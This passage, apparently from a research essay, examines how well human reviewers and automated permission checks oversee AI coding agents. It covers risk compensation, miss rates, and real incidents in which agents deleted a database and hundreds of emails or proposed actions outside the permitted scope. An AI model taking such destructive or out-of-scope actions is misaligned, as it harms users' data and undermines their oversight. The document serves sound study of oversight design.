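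Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, avoided this problem because their participants had nothing to repair. They asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions, lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result, were correct for the short functions they accompanied. The programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one, which gives Premise 3 some support. But neither study made anyone check for less time, so a third factor, such as interest in the task, could explain both the extra time and the better result.

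### Task expertise

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves as better Python programmers fixed more silent defects.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Each person faced two silent defects, so the beginners fixed about 2 of 12 and the advanced programmers about 8 of 14. Two more fixes would have doubled the beginners' rate. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, and with 36 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6.

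Kaufman and colleagues had more than twice as many participants and found no such link. Neither programming experience, Python expertise nor practice at writing assertions predicted who judged correctly. Overall, the programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. They did somewhat better than guessing, since they rejected only 26% of the correct assertions, but they were far from reliable. For a function that finds the items two lists share, 92% recognised the correct assertion and 10% spotted the wrong one.

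Expertise may have helped more in Dissanayake and colleagues' task than in Kaufman and colleagues'. Dissanayake's participants could run the code on their own examples, so a skilled programmer could think of a revealing test and try it. Kaufman's participants read assertions in an online survey. The smaller study may also have found a link by chance.

A follow-up by Kaufman and colleagues bears on Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users have "more honed instincts". Ten programmers, nine of them with more than five years' experience, thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. People may fall back on intuition when a case is hard, so intuition may not have caused the errors. But these programmers' sense that something looked right was not a good reason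 to stop checking.

### Tool familiarity

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, experience with AI agents did not predict success. People who often gave agents long tasks were no more thorough, and no better at fixing silent defects, than people who rarely did. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, how much programmers used language models did not predict their accuracy either.

These results don't support the claim that frequent users become careless or the claim that they become better overseers, and they are weak evidence against both. With 36 participants, Dissanayake and colleagues could have missed an effect of agent experience as large as the one they found for Python skill. No participant had used their agent before the study, so they measured whether experience with other agents carries over to a new one. A programmer who has used one agent for several hundred sessions may know things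 about it that wouldn't help with the agent in the study.

Anthropic ran a much larger experiment, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked in an environment set up for the experiment. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

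Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Those who saw it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic tested auto mode's automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 89% of them, a rate that did not fall in longer sessions.

The testers also caught few of the commands that the automated check missed. They had refused 6 of the 116 commands it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). Commands that got past the check therefore seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

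The fall from 17% to 5% explains few of the misses, although it looks like direct support for premise 3. If every tester had refused at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline accounts for about 36 of the 910 commands that testers approved. Testers would have approved most of the rest even if their attention had not declined, because most of them missed the command early in the session too. Each session also had only one planted command, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

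### Why a long session differs from long experience

A tester who has answered 50 prompts in an afternoon differs from a programmer who has used the agent for a year. In the eye-tracking study by Vance and colleagues, about half of the lost attention returned overnight, so some of the tester's should also return by the next day. The tester also has little chance to learn from mistakes, whereas a programmer who approves a bad command may spend the evening restoring files and then read such commands more carefully for months.

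Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through fastest from the start. In that case, some of the decline would come from differences between testers, as with the users who reached 750 sessions of Claude Code. To measure the effect of long experience, researchers would need to plant dangerous commands in the same people's sessions in their first week and again months later.

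Testers may also behave differently from people working on their own projects. An owner who misses a dangerous command could lose real files, and knows which folders matter and which commands are normal. A tester in a temporary environment has nothing to lose and might reasonably assume that someone has made it safe. These differences suggest that owners would catch more dangerous commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than an owner hurrying to finish a job. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands ordinary users catch.

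### Failure knowledge

After the first round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

| What participants did with a silent defect | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
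| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed the defect | 27.8% | 51.4% |

Participants were no more likely to do extra checking than before, but they benefited more from it. Only the last two improvements were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks.

The feedback may have given participants failure knowledge, because it showed them that this agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong. But everyone received the feedback, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice with the interface and this type of problem. Some participants may also have learned more about the experiment than about the agent. One said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions". The three kinds of task came in the same order in both rounds, so someone whose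 second solution failed in the first round might have checked the second task more carefully in the second round.

Seeing the agent fail visibly had a less consistent effect. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure in the same round, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert and that a single success undid the effect.

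The second figure, 9%, comes from only six people, most of whom contributed two tasks each, so a few careless or unlucky participants could have produced it. Fading alertness also doesn't explain such a low figure well. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before any visible failure, so if extra alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. Over all the tasks that came after a visible failure, the rate was 40%, so there was no sign of a lasting benefit.

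A programmer who sees a check catch an agent's mistake learns that the agent makes mistakes, but may also come to trust the checks more. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study likewise became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. A programmer who has watched the tests catch ten crashes may be no better prepared for a refund mistake that the tests don't cover.

### Knowing about AI in general

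Someone can know how AI systems work without having used a particular agent or knowing where it fails. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether this general knowledge protects people from bad advice. In a 2022 survey, about 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

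People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The curve does not show who caught more errors, because changing an answer is the right decision when the advice is correct. A closer measure is the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one rather than the reverse. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The measure of background combines quiz answers, having heard about AI, and experience of using it or programming, so we can't tell which of them helped. The top of the scale also rests on few people,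 since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the others. Cadets also knew more about AI, but in a statistical model that included both groups, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Military training, stronger motivation or another difference may have protected the cadets. Chatbots also became common during the three years between the surveys, which may have contributed to the gap.

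Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials. But that count appears to include people who already agreed with the advice and so had no reason to change their answer. We therefore can't tell from it whether the cadets' caution also led them to ignore good advice.

A short lesson about AI can have that drawback. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works and where it goes wrong, and the rest read a brief introduction.

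| Text the students read | Accepted a wrong answer | Rejected a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Explanation of limits and risks | 48.7% | 36.8% |

The drop in accepting wrong answers could easily be due to chance, while the rise in rejecting correct ones was statistically significant. The text seems to have made students more suspicious without helping them tell good answers from bad. Better teaching may do more, since *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy programme improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

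Faulty AI suggestions can still mislead people who have had 20 hours of AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

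If the scores average all six cases, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those three were about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who saw the errors. But every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

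### Confidence and the effort of checking

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were usually confident even when they missed a silent defect, so they often would not have known to ask for help. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed (79%). After they saw their first results, they fixed far more defects, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

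Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks, not for comparing different people. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect, although finding it may itself have made them feel thorough.

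An agent's explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. Kaufman and colleagues added AI-written comments to some of their assertions. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required raised average confidence from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25, while accuracy was, if anything, lower (54% compared with 63%). A programmer who reads the agent's summary before the diff may feel more confident for the same reason.

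Knowing more about AI may make overconfidence worse. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which ChatGPT users overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more. But in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test and guessed too low on average. People without AI underestimated by 0.93 questions and those with ordinary AI help by 0.53, though the differences between the study's groups were small enough to be chance. The test did not measure whether people could catch an AI system's errors, an ability they may find harder to judge in themselves.

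Overseers may also check less because checking is tiring, however much they know. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a practitioner who felt accountable for an AI agent's work described reading the results line by line and having to "work harder" with AI. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found in an experiment on understanding code that AI help increased people's mental workload, apparently because they had to read the code and compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding of it.

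Experience did not reduce that burden. People who knew Java well read code more efficiently when they worked alone, but AI help increased their workload about as much as it did for less experienced people. Experts may tire of checking as quickly as beginners, even if they know better what to look for. Neither study counted missed faults, so they can't show how many errors a tired overseer misses.

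## Whether relaxed caution cancels the safety gains

Premise 4 says that the loss of care is as large as the gain from safeguards and skill. Testing it means counting more than missed faults, because a user who feels safe may also give an agent more work and more access. We can write the expected harm over a month as

harm = *N* × *m* × *S*,

where *N* is the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes, *m* is the share of them that get through, and *S* is the average severity of those that do.

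Suppose the programmer with several hundred sessions of experience turns on an automated check, which immediately lowers *m*. She may then hand over a week's work instead of an afternoon's, so the agent takes more actions and *N* rises. If she also gives it the password to the live customer database, *S* rises, and *N* rises again because more of the agent's possible actions are now dangerous. If she stops reading the diff, *m* goes part of the way back up. Because the factors multiply, doubling all three would make the harm eight times as large.

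### What the tester experiment implies

In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command. The results give estimates of *m* for human review and for the automated check.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

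Human review missed 86.4% of the commands and the check missed 11.0%. Together they would have missed 10.4%, so the testers' review added little to the check. If people reviewed this badly and then stopped reviewing once the check was running, 116 commands would get through instead of 110, which would offset less than 1% of the check's benefit.

For such people, only a large rise in *N* or *S* could cancel the gain. If the check replaces human review and severity stays the same, dangerous proposals would have to rise about 7.8 times (910/116) before as many got through as before. If they rise to *r* times their old number,

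offset = (*r* − 1) × 116 / (910 − 116).

A 25% rise in dangerous proposals gives an offset of about 4%, and a fivefold rise gives about 58%. These rises are illustrative, because the study did not measure how users change their tasks when they have a check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has the same limitation, because its participants supervised the same 18 actions under every set of permission rules.

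### Dangers that the check often misses

The result also depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

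*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher miss rate. The researchers gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and often didn't make clear which jobs or files the agent could touch. Claude Code proposed 24 actions outside the permitted scope, and its permission check approved 13 of them (54%). When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions, the check approved 10 on one occasion and 16 on another. The checks in two competing products, Codex and Qwen Code, did worse.

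The next table applies all three miss rates to the same calculation, on the assumption that people would miss 86.4% in every case.

| Share the check misses | Rise in dangerous proposals that cancels the gain | Offset after a 25% rise | Offset after a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% (planted commands) | 7.8 times | 4% | 58% |
| 17% (52 real actions) | 5.1 times | 6% | 98% |
| 54% (actions outside an unclear scope) | 1.6 times | 42% | about 670% |

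The assumption about people is probably too pessimistic for the last row. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the tools' output, such as a rule against deleting a colleague's files. The check had no access to these rules, but a user might know them. If she would have missed fewer than 54% of the actions, replacing her with the check increases harm even if she changes nothing else. Anthropic similarly concedes of its 17% figure that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

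Yang and colleagues also show that vaguer requests could raise *N* even if the user grants no new permission. When a request named its target, Claude Code never proposed an out-of-scope action. It did so for 6% of requests that identified the target by one ticket number, and for 38% of those that gave a range of tickets. Once the researchers added a clear statement of scope, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. A user who gets used to an agent and writes vaguer requests could therefore face several times as many dangerous proposals, and the check is bad at stopping that kind. There is no evidence yet that experienced users write vaguer requests. Some of the developers interviewed in 2025 instead kept adding to their agents' standing instructions.

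### Harm in real sessions

Real users can change their tasks, so their sessions should reflect some of the effects that the tester experiment left out. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

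These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many manual and auto mode sessions its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. This could happen if the systems flag sessions because the check blocked something, since many harmless auto mode sessions would then be flagged.

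Users also chose their mode, because auto mode was still optional. Anthropic had advised against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, they kept manual approval for their most dangerous work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison also leaves out harm that users explicitly requested. If people feel safer and ask for something reckless, the damage may not count, even though risk compensation predicts it.

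We could try to estimate the offset by combining this comparison with the experiment. Serious harm was 62% less common in flagged auto mode sessions, whereas based on the experiment we would expect it to be 87% less common. If relaxed caution explains the gap, it offset 29% of the expected reduction. But the gap could also come from real users catching more than the testers did, or from how Anthropic selected the sessions. The comparison is weak evidence against a complete offset and can't support a specific figure.

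Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. It published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default, and in the same announcement it advertised that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let 11% of the planted commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

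### Whether safeguards lead users to attempt more

Auto mode meets Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation. Users can see it working, they save time by relying on it, and they are free to give the agent more to do. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* promotes this response by presenting the mode as a way to "run longer tasks with fewer interruptions".

It is less clear how much more danger users take on. If dangerous proposals rose in step with the 25% increase in pull requests, the offset would be about 4% at the check's 11% miss rate. But early adopters of auto mode may have been more productive already. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Nine is more than the 7.8 needed to cancel the gain, but longer stretches don't necessarily mean more danger, because an agent that does the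 same work with fewer pauses also goes longer between interruptions.

Better models may have a similar effect to better safeguards. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) estimated how long an experienced person would need to do what users asked of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In December 2025, 35.4% of active individual users made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more, and requests have become substantially more complex since then. Users were gaining experience while the models improved, so the two causes can't be separated in this trend. Larger tasks also aren't necessarily more dangerous if the agent makes fewer mistakes per action.

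People who have used an agent for a while also feel more comfortable delegating to it. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people rated their comfort with letting a scheduling agent plan at about 5 out of 7 before trying it and about 6.5 afterwards. This increase in comfort is a step towards granting the agent more access, though it may have been justified if the agent worked well.

Other users are selective about what they hand over. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and An (2026) watched 20 students use a general-purpose agent for everyday tasks. The students gave it wide freedom when little was at stake but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible or visible to other people. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) took away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't want. Turning on auto mode can also narrow an agent's freedom,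 because Claude Code then ignores rules that let any Python program run and sends those commands to the check instead.

A sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, can lose its benefit in another way. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. A user who opens the sandbox for convenience gives up its protection, just as a farmer does by leaving a tractor's rollover frame folded.

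*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) extends the idea of risk compensation to tools that undo an agent's mistakes. It argues that system designers have less reason to prevent a mistake if undoing it takes almost no effort. The paper does not measure this effect, but reliance on being able to undo a mistake did play a part in one well-documented loss.

### Losses among experienced users

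Alexey Grigorev runs free online courses and teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explained how Claude Code deleted the database behind his course website. He had turned off permission prompts and was adding a second project to the same infrastructure, even though the agent had recommended keeping the two separate.

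On Grigorev's new laptop, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating duplicates. While the agent was cleaning these up, he brought over the old record, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. The agent then suggested deleting everything with one command. Grigorev agreed, not realising that this would now delete the live site too.

Grigorev didn't panic at first, because he knew that a backup ran every night. But deleting the database had also deleted the backups he could see. Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy, which took about a day to restore. Grigorev had task expertise, and he said afterwards that his remaining problem was overconfidence in his Terraform skills. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, quotes him admitting that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". A permission prompt might not have prevented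 the deletion, since he approved it in conversation. For the same reason, a grader might class the harm as requested and leave it out of a comparison like Anthropic's.

An agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks before giving it her real one. She had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. In a post that Willison quotes, she explained that the real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, which made it lose her instruction. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

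Yue said she "got overconfident" because the test had gone well, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her weeks of success were evidence of how the agent handled a small inbox, but they couldn't reveal a fault that only a large one would trigger. Moving to the real inbox made a fault more likely and its consequences worse, so both *N* and *S* rose.

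Reports from companies are harder to interpret. Nolan describes a December outage at Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported that it followed changes engineers had let an AI coding tool make, but Amazon blamed user error. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

These cases show that neither skill nor professional knowledge of AI safety reliably prevents a serious loss. They can't show whether experienced users suffer such losses more often than beginners, because experienced users run more sessions and have more valuable things to lose, and journalists are more likely to write about an expert's mistake.

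### Why the average can hide severe failures

Severe harm is rare among the problems that developers notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In about 90.5% of these, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust, while 8.4% caused easily reversible damage. Eleven episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as the deletion of unsaved work. The severity grades are approximate, since the model that assigned them agreed with human experts only 64% of the time.

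Even so few severe cases can account for much of the total harm. If each of the roughly 14,600 mild episodes wasted ten minutes, together they would waste about 2,400 hours. The 11 severe ones would waste as much time if each wasted about 220 hours, which is possible when a company loses a live system.

A safeguard may therefore prevent most incidents, but users may relax so much that there are as many severe ones as before. In the invented example below, a minor incident wastes 1 hour and a severe one wastes 500.

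| | Minor incidents | Severe incidents | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| With the safeguard and unchanged behaviour | 100 | 0.2 | 200 |
| With the safeguard and relaxed users | 120 | 2 | 1,120 |

Relaxed caution offsets about 2% of the safeguard's benefit when measured by number of incidents, 51% when measured by hours lost, and 100% for severe incidents alone. Most users would correctly report that the safeguard had made their work safer, but they could not anticipate the severe cases from their own experience.

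Tang and colleagues' data show that problems can be less frequent but more severe. Developers tend to delegate broader tasks to agents they run from the command line than to those in a code editor. Command-line sessions had fewer than half as many problems per turn (0.051 compared with 0.132). But among the problems that damaged something, 39% affected the wider project or outside systems, compared with 14% in editors. That works out to roughly 1.5 episodes of wider damage per 1,000 turns on the command line and 1.7 in editors, so the command line's advantage is much smaller for wider damage than for problems overall. The two groups also used different agents for different work, so delegation may not be the cause of these differences.

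The overall rate of problems per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Better agents may have more than made up for any loss of care, but part of the fall could also have come from developers checking less. The researchers could count a problem only if the developer objected to it, and developers who checked less would have objected less.

### Data that would measure the offset

To measure the offset, researchers need to estimate how much harm a safeguard would have prevented if users' behavior hadn't changed. They could run the safeguard on a record of actions from before its introduction, then compare the estimate with the harm that followed, per user per month. Measuring harm per session or per action would leave out the effect of users handing more work to the AI, just as deaths per mile leave out the effect of people driving more. Graders should judge severity without knowing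 which mode the user was in, and should include harm that users asked for.

Researchers would also need to record separately the access users grant, the size of their tasks, the dangerous actions their agents propose (including those the check blocks), and the faults that get through. Otherwise, a constant level of harm could mean either that the safeguard did nothing or that it worked but users took more risks. Researchers would need to measure useful work too, because a user who accepts slightly more harm for twice the output may be better off overall.

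Anthropic's staggered rollout of auto mode offers a natural experiment. Auto mode became the default on individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release extended it to every plan. Researchers could compare how harm changed among customers who got the new default early and among those still waiting for it. Including everyone on each plan, whichever mode they chose, would keep cautious users who switched back to prompts from distorting the result. Large companies may still have responded differently to the new models released in the same months, so it would have been better to choose at random who got the default first.

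Testing whether a safeguard reduces severe harm would require a very large study. If such harm occurred in one session in 10,000, researchers would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the safeguard had halved the rate. They would need more if a few heavy users accounted for many of the sessions.

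## Designing the overseer's role

A team that runs a coding agent has to decide who should review the agent's work, and how, without waiting for a study of 470,000 sessions. It can choose a remedy that suits the cause of the problem. For example, it can show fewer prompts to a programmer who has stopped reading them, or bring in a more knowledgeable colleague when a careful programmer can't judge a database command. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from airport security and laboratory experiments, because few researchers have tested them on people who oversee AI agents.

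### Fewer prompts with better information

Habituation grows with repetition, so the simplest remedy is to ask less often. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and asks the user about every one. If she catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she stops 1.4 on average. Now suppose the agent asks only about the 50 commands that look irreversible or high-stakes, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful ones. If she catches 17% of those eight, the rate testers managed early in a session, she still stops 1.4 on average. She might do better, because about one prompt in six now involves a harmful command, instead of one in a hundred.

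However, two harmful commands now run without a prompt. A rule that selects commands by their wording can miss a routine-looking setup script that deletes files, so the team also needs an automated check or a backup. The agent must also ask before it takes an irreversible step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking only afterwards results in "notification rather than control".

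A useful prompt before a deletion would say which files will be deleted, whether a copy exists, and which part of the user's request the deletion serves. Showing the user everything would not serve the same purpose, because the full record can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it.

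Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of reversible work and show it as a single diff. For consequential decisions, they suggest that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. They also cite early evidence that people like systems that reduce over-reliance less, so people may avoid a tool if its prompts are too demanding.

Reviewing a plan can replace dozens of prompts, but it protects the user only if the agent follows the plan. A tool could check this by comparing the finished work with the plan and listing every difference, such as a changed file that was not in the plan.

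### Planted test faults

Because screeners rarely see real bombs or guns, airports insert stored X-ray images of them into the scans of real passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately tells her whether it was a test. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. About 2.9% of the bags contained a planted image.

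To find out whether the scores reflect real ability, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. The screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of planted images than of real items, so a screener who finds 90% of planted images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats.

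A score based on a few tests mostly reflects luck. The next table shows how many planted images each screener had to see in half a year for the scores to reach a given reliability, which is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in ability.

| Use of the score | Reliability | Planted images per screener |
|---|---|---|
| Rough guide, or comparing groups | 0.7 | 93 to 189 |
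| Decisions that affect a screener, minimum | 0.8 | 159 to 324 |
| Decisions that affect a screener, ideal | 0.9 | 357 to 728 |

The number of tests needed to score a screener reliably rose over the four years because most screeners came to score near the top, which made them harder to tell apart. If code review is similar, a programmer who receives two planted faults a week would need about a year to get a rough score and about two years to get one that could fairly affect her pay. By then both she and the agent would have changed. A small team should therefore use planted faults to measure the team as a whole, without ranking its members.

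Planted targets can also improve detection. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched displays for rare letters. The experimenters mixed in extra displays that always contained a target and told students afterwards where it was. This helped students find more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. In one experiment with 32 students, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, so they missed about a quarter fewer targets. The extra displays added at least a fifth to the work, and in two experiments students also took 6% to 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target.

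The benefit did not spread to other targets. When students searched for both a T and an O but the planted displays contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. A team that plants only calculation errors shouldn't expect its reviewers to notice more leaked passwords. It needs to plant every kind of fault that could do serious harm, including kinds the agent has not yet produced.

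Teams can test AI reviewers in the same way. Lijo's AI reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors when it looked up one figure per draft, and all of them when it looked up nine. A team could use such a test to decide how much checking to pay for. Testing an AI reviewer hundreds of times also costs much less than testing a person that often.

Other tools test whether the user is paying attention. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, added attention checks to a tool that suggests code to students. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer looking at suggestions did better. These are correlations, so they don't show that the checks made anyone more attentive.

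One objection to planted tests is that reviewers will learn to spot them. In X-ray baggage screening, a planted bomb may appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) describes a study in which 83 screeners viewed 600 images containing planted threats. About one image in six looked artificial. Odd angles made threats slightly easier to find. The paper estimates that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

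Planted code could be easier to recognise if a colleague writes it in a different style from the agent's. Using faults the agent actually made and retiring each one after a few uses would help. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but Buser and colleagues still could not rule out that scores rose because screeners remembered the images.

Reviewers can also learn the wrong lesson from tests. If screeners only encounter planted threats, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that their alarm wasn't a test. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests with real objects. A programmer who reports a fault and learns that nobody planted it should take it more seriously. The team must also keep planted faults out of live code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors but warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance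 and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

### Correcting misplaced trust

New reviewers can practise on real faults from the agent's work, looking for them before seeing the answers. The practice set should include faults the agent failed to mention and wrong explanations it gave, because the students in the spacecraft experiments became careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. It should also include correct work, or reviewers may learn to reject everything, much as the Estonian school students rejected more correct answers after reading about ChatGPT's limits.

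Reviewers also need to know which faults they missed. The team can give feedback on a planted fault within minutes, but a real one may surface months later in someone else's work. The team can then trace it to the review that passed it and show the reviewer what evidence was available at the time. If the team also assigns blame, people may stop reporting faults. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations define in advance what counts as an incident, and that the definition include results from an unsound method.

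Reviewers may also trust the automatic tests too much. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could say what a passed check establishes and list the requirements it leaves untested. One of their participants found an untested requirement unaided. The example supplied with the task did not test whether the code treated capital and small letters the same, so the participant tested this and the code failed.

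After a model update, some of the team's evidence about the agent is out of date. The easiest check is to rerun the tasks on which earlier versions failed, but this can't reveal new kinds of failure. The team can also check a random sample of the new version's work in full. If 59 sampled changes contain no faults, the team can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 5%, provided that its checks find every fault. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, it would need 299 changes without a fault.

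A team with 400 changes and one update a month would need to fully check about one in seven changes to meet the weaker standard, and three quarters to meet the stronger one. Most teams could meet the stronger standard only for their riskiest code.

### Choosing reviewers and keeping their skill in use

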